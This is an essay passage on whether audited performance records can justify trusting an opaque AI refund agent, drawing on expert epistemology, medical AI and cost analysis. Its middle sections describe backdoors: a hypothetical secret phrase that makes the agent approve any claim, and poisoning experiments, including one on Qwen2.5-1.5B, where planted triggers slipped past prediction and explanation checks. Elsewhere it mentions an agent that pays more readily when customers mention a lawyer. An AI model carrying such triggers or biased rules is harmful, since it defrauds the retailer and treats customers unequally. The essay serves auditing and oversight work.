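The retailer's auditors could certify simple refunds by comparing the agent's payments with the refund terms, without knowing how the agent works out what a customer is owed. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a record checked this way is enough reason to trust a system that nobody can explain.

### Judging by results

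People face a similar problem whenever they consult a specialist. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past records. He thinks past records may be the best evidence, although signs of bias are often easier for a novice to find. A fluent argument may come from practice at debating, and agreement from many experts adds little if they all repeat what one teacher told them.

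Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's record without having the expert's knowledge, because a question can be hard at one time and easy later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know how to repair a car can tell whether it starts after a repair. Such questions often have so many possible answers that a run of correct ones is unlikely to be luck. The novice can then conclude that the expert has special knowledge and a method for using it, without learning what the method is.

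Goldman admits that novices often can't obtain a record. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses. A certificate helps because one auditor compiles the record for everyone who needs it.

However, a good record is weaker evidence of general expertise for an agent than for a person. Someone who has correctly predicted twenty eclipses can almost certainly predict the next one. The agent in the earlier login experiment succeeded 26 times in a row on one version of a page, but had failed in 38% of runs on a version with three fewer links.

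In medicine, results have sometimes been more dependable than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Radical mastectomy, by contrast, was based on the plausible theory that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false, after many women had undergone a more drastic operation than they needed.

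If an unexplained system diagnoses patients more accurately than one that doctors understand, choosing the less accurate system will harm some patients. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that some authors therefore call a general preference for explainable systems a possible "lethal prejudice". It replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. This matters in practice because an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

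Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed a theory of when scientists may rely on computer simulations that are too fast and complex for anyone to follow. The theory, computational reliabilism, builds on the idea that people are justified in holding a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, lists the four kinds of evidence that Durán and Formanek accept:

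- methods for verifying the software and validating its results
- analysis of whether the results are robust
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Each of these sources must be reliable. Durán later extended the theory to other algorithms. Marchal and colleagues take a similar view of AI agents. They think people can be justified in accepting the agents' results as long as the agents reliably track the truth, whether or not they understand it.

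A deployment record is evidence of the third kind, and we have to rely on it more for a language model than for many simulations. A simulation of a bridge uses equations that engineers have tested separately, so their expertise gives us reason to trust its results before anyone has used it. But nobody has written down equivalent equations for how a language model handles a refund.

### Cases missing from the record

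A well-checked record can be used to estimate an agent's success rate on future requests if they are of the same kinds, and in the same proportions, as past ones. An explanation would add little to that estimate. It is more useful for predicting what will happen when the requests change.

Suppose 20 of the 200 simple refunds that the retailer checked were for discounted items, and five of the six mistakes were among them. An investigator then discovers that when a receipt shows two prices, the agent sometimes refunds the original price instead of the price paid. The error rate is 25% for discounted items and about 0.6% for the rest. If discounted items rose from 10% to 60% of simple refunds after a big sale, the agent's overall error rate would rise from 3% to about 15%. The retailer could predict this before the sale, but only if it knew that the agent sometimes confuses the two prices.

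The record would have given the same warning if the retailer had calculated separate success rates for discounted and full-price items. But refunds can be divided in countless ways, and the retailer had no reason to choose this one until someone had found the cause.

Caruana and colleagues found a more dangerous example in a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have sent these patients home. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and correct how asthma affected the predicted risk.

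People who favor judging models by their accuracy say that the model predicted what it was trained to predict, and that the mistake would be to use it for something else without testing it first. They are right that a certificate should cover only the tested use. But someone still has to notice when a new use differs from the tested one, which is easier for people who know what drives the predictions.

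### A proof about hidden failures

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, offer a proof that a record of predictions can't reveal every failure in advance. They compare two models. The first gives each case *x* a score *s*(*x*), which determines its answer. The second adds a hidden term to the score:

*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* × *v*(*x*).

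Here *W* is a large number, and *v* is a feature that equals zero in every case the certifier examines. The two models therefore give identical answers in those cases, so any certificate based only on the answers and the true outcomes must be the same for both. When the feature later appears, the second model's score changes by *W*, which can make its answers wrong. In a simulated example, the first model was right 82% of the time in later use and the second 41%.

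For the refund agent, the hidden feature might be a secret phrase that makes it approve any claim. If no customer used the phrase during the twelve weeks, the record would be the same whether or not the agent had this feature.

The proof is correct but narrower than the paper's title suggests. As Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, it shows that such a pair of models can exist, not that real models usually contain hidden terms. It also applies only to certification before the feature appears. If the retailer keeps checking payments, it can discover the problem once people start using the phrase, but by then it will have lost some money.

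The paper's experiments provide weaker support for its proposed solution, certifying a model's explanations as well as its predictions. In one experiment, a simple model predicted which of 30,066 Telegram messages people would forward widely. The researchers planted a rare cue in up to 80% of the widely forwarded messages used for training, so the model learned to associate the cue with popularity. They could then fool the model by adding the cue to other messages. At the strongest setting, the model misclassified 88% of the altered messages, compared with 28% without the planted cue. Its accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made that task easier too.

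The researchers also measured how far the model's explanation, a list of the weights it gave to different pieces of text, had moved from a trusted earlier version. The measure starts at zero, and they reject any model that scores above 0.20. The score rose with the strength of the attack, which is a useful warning sign, but only from 0.10 to 0.18. A certifier using the paper's limit would have approved even the most compromised model.

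The researchers repeated the attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of one class of training messages, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The results of the usual prediction checks hardly changed, and the explanation check also missed the trigger because the researchers ran it only on messages without the phrase. In a separate test with no planted phrase, the model's explanations varied enough to reach or exceed the 0.20 limit, so the explanation certificate gave little useful information about this model. The attack results come from only one run at each level of contamination.

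Reading a model's weights can reveal a hidden feature in a simple model, but nobody can yet do this dependably for a large language model. A company that rents its model usually can't see the weights anyway. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest that in that case, certification should happen where someone can see them, for example through an audit at the supplier. The retailer can also send the agent unusual requests before anyone else does, and rely on its daily payment limit to cap the losses from requests it didn't think to try.

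### What the customer can ask for

A customer who is refused a refund will want to know why. Telling her that the agent is right 97% of the time doesn't answer her question, since her case may be among the other 3%. Someone has to be able to examine the decision and change it.

Justifying an agent's decision doesn't always require an explanation of how the agent works. In a refund case, an employee can look up the purchase, apply the refund terms and tell the customer what she is owed. Koskinen draws a similar distinction in science, where the justification for a claim doesn't have to follow the thinking that led to it but does have to be open to public scrutiny. For example, a mathematician may guess a theorem in a dream, as long as the published proof is sound.

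Trust is harder to justify when nobody can support a claim separately from the system's answer. If an AI system classifies an image by a process that no one can follow, its answer may be the only support for the claim. Koskinen argues that scientists may then have nothing better to offer than an approximate account written afterwards. The refund agent raises fewer difficulties because customers and the retailer can refer to the same written terms.

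The agent's reasons can matter even when its payment was correct. If it pays more readily when a customer mentions a lawyer, as in the earlier example, some of those customers will be owed their refunds, and their payments will count as successes, like the correct results with procedural violations. But a customer with an equally good claim who doesn't mention a lawyer may be refused or have to wait. An investigator who knew why the agent had paid could look for such customers.

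Blackman reviewed the arguments for and against requiring explanations in medical AI, and found the case against unexplained systems convincing when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole. The same distinction makes sense for refunds. When staff approve every payment, an employee can justify each decision to the customer. Once the agent pays or refuses on its own, the retailer should give every customer a simple way to ask an employee to decide the case again from the purchase record.

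### Explanations from outside the agent

An explanation is useful for these purposes only if it is accurate, and an agent's own explanation can leave out what influenced the agent. Investigators can get better explanations by studying the agent from outside.

| Explanation | How someone obtains it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | By asking the agent | A possible cause to investigate |
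| An approximate model | By fitting a simpler model to the agent's decisions | Which features usually accompany a decision |
| A controlled experiment | By changing one detail and running the request again | Whether that detail changes the decision |
| An inspection of the system | By studying its internal calculations | How a simple model weighs its inputs, but much less about a large language model |

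People often call the second kind "explainable AI". HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* describes a paper by Babic and colleagues, who point out that the original, opaque system still makes the decisions and the simpler model only imitates its results. An interpretable system makes its decisions with a function that people can read. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Both points can be true, because an approximation that is right about most patients may be useful in ordinary cases even though it is a poor guide to the unusual ones, where an explanation matters most.

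Experiments can find causes without a complete explanation. Koskinen describes a small, colourful patch, designed by Brown and colleagues (2018), that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then identified the scene as a toaster, whatever else was in it. It is still not entirely clear why the patch works, but developers who know about it can test for the weakness. The retailer could similarly test its agent by running the same refund requests with and without a discount.

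### What checking does to trust

Koskinen distinguishes trust from reliance. If a rope we rely on breaks, we are only disappointed, but a colleague who invents data betrays us, because colleagues can take responsibility for what they do. Many philosophers of science hold that research depends on trust in this stronger sense, since no scientist can repeat everyone else's work.

Scientists have usually been able to rely on instruments they didn't understand because they could trust the people who designed them. Koskinen argues that opaque AI systems break this arrangement because even their developers can't fully explain the results, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility for them. She doesn't think a history of reliable results solves the problem, because it gives scientists a reason to rely on the system but no responsible person to trust.

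A certificate only partly answers her objection. The auditors can take responsibility for drawing a random sample, checking the payments properly and reporting the failures, though not for how the refund agent reasons. If they invent results, they have betrayed the retailer and its customers. The retailer can also take responsibility for deciding that a 3% error rate is acceptable and for repaying customers who lose money. For refunds this is probably enough. A certificate is less satisfactory when a system's judgments involve values people haven't agreed on, because a success rate can't show whether those values are acceptable.

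Checking changes whom the retailer has to trust. If an employee independently works out every refund before the retailer pays it, the retailer doesn't need to rely on the agent's answers. But it needs to trust the employee, who might copy the agent's figure to save time. It could ask a second employee to check the first, but then it would have to trust the second. Koskinen makes the same point about science, where every form of quality control requires some trust in the people who carry it out.

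The purpose of a certificate is to let the retailer check fewer refunds. For unchecked refunds, the retailer relies on the agent because of its earlier results, and on the auditors to have reported those results honestly. How many refunds to leave unchecked depends on what mistakes and checks cost.

### How much to check

Suppose an uncaught wrong refund costs €80 on average, including complaints and lost customers, and a check costs €4. (These costs are invented, like the rest of the case.) Assume also that each check takes place before payment and catches every error. Checking a refund then saves money if

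error rate × €80 > €4,

which means an error rate above 5%.

| | Complex | Simple |
|---|---|---|
| Completions in twelve weeks | 320 | 1,580 |
| Error rate | 20% | 3% |
| Expected cost of one unchecked refund | €16 | €2.40 |
| Total cost if staff check none | €5,120 | €3,792 |
| Total cost if staff check all | €1,280 | €6,320 |

The retailer should therefore check every complex refund, which saves it €3,840 in twelve weeks. Checking every simple refund would cost €2,528 more than the mistakes it prevented.

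But if the retailer stopped checking simple refunds, it would no longer know whether the error rate was still 3%. Checking a random sample of 200 every twelve weeks would cost €800 and catch about six mistakes, saving €480, so keeping the record current would cost a net €320 each time. If the error rate rose to 10%, an unchecked refund would cost €8 on average, and staff should go back to checking them all.

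The decision about simple refunds is closer than it looks. The lower confidence bound on the agent's success rate is 94.2%, so the record is compatible with an error rate of 5.8%. At that rate, an unchecked refund would cost €4.64 on average, slightly more than a check. Continued sampling would show whether the true error rate is below the 5% break-even point.

Real checks also miss some errors. If staff catch only 80% of them, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 6.25%, rather than 5%. Checking a complex refund would still prevent an average loss of €12.80 at a cost of €4. But if the reviewer were a second agent that missed 92% of the first agent's mistakes, as in the earlier example of two agents with the same model, a check would prevent an average loss of only €1.28, so it would save money only if it cost less than that.

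The €80 should include what customers lose, even when they never complain. If the retailer counted only its own costs, it would have a reason to check less in the cases where customers can't protect themselves.

An explanation can also make checking cheaper. If a fresh sample confirmed that a quarter of refunds for discounted items are wrong, the retailer could check all 158 of them for €632 and prevent about 40 mistakes that would otherwise cost about €3,160. It could leave most of the other simple refunds unchecked, because their error rate is 0.6% and mistakes cost less than 50 cents per refund on average.
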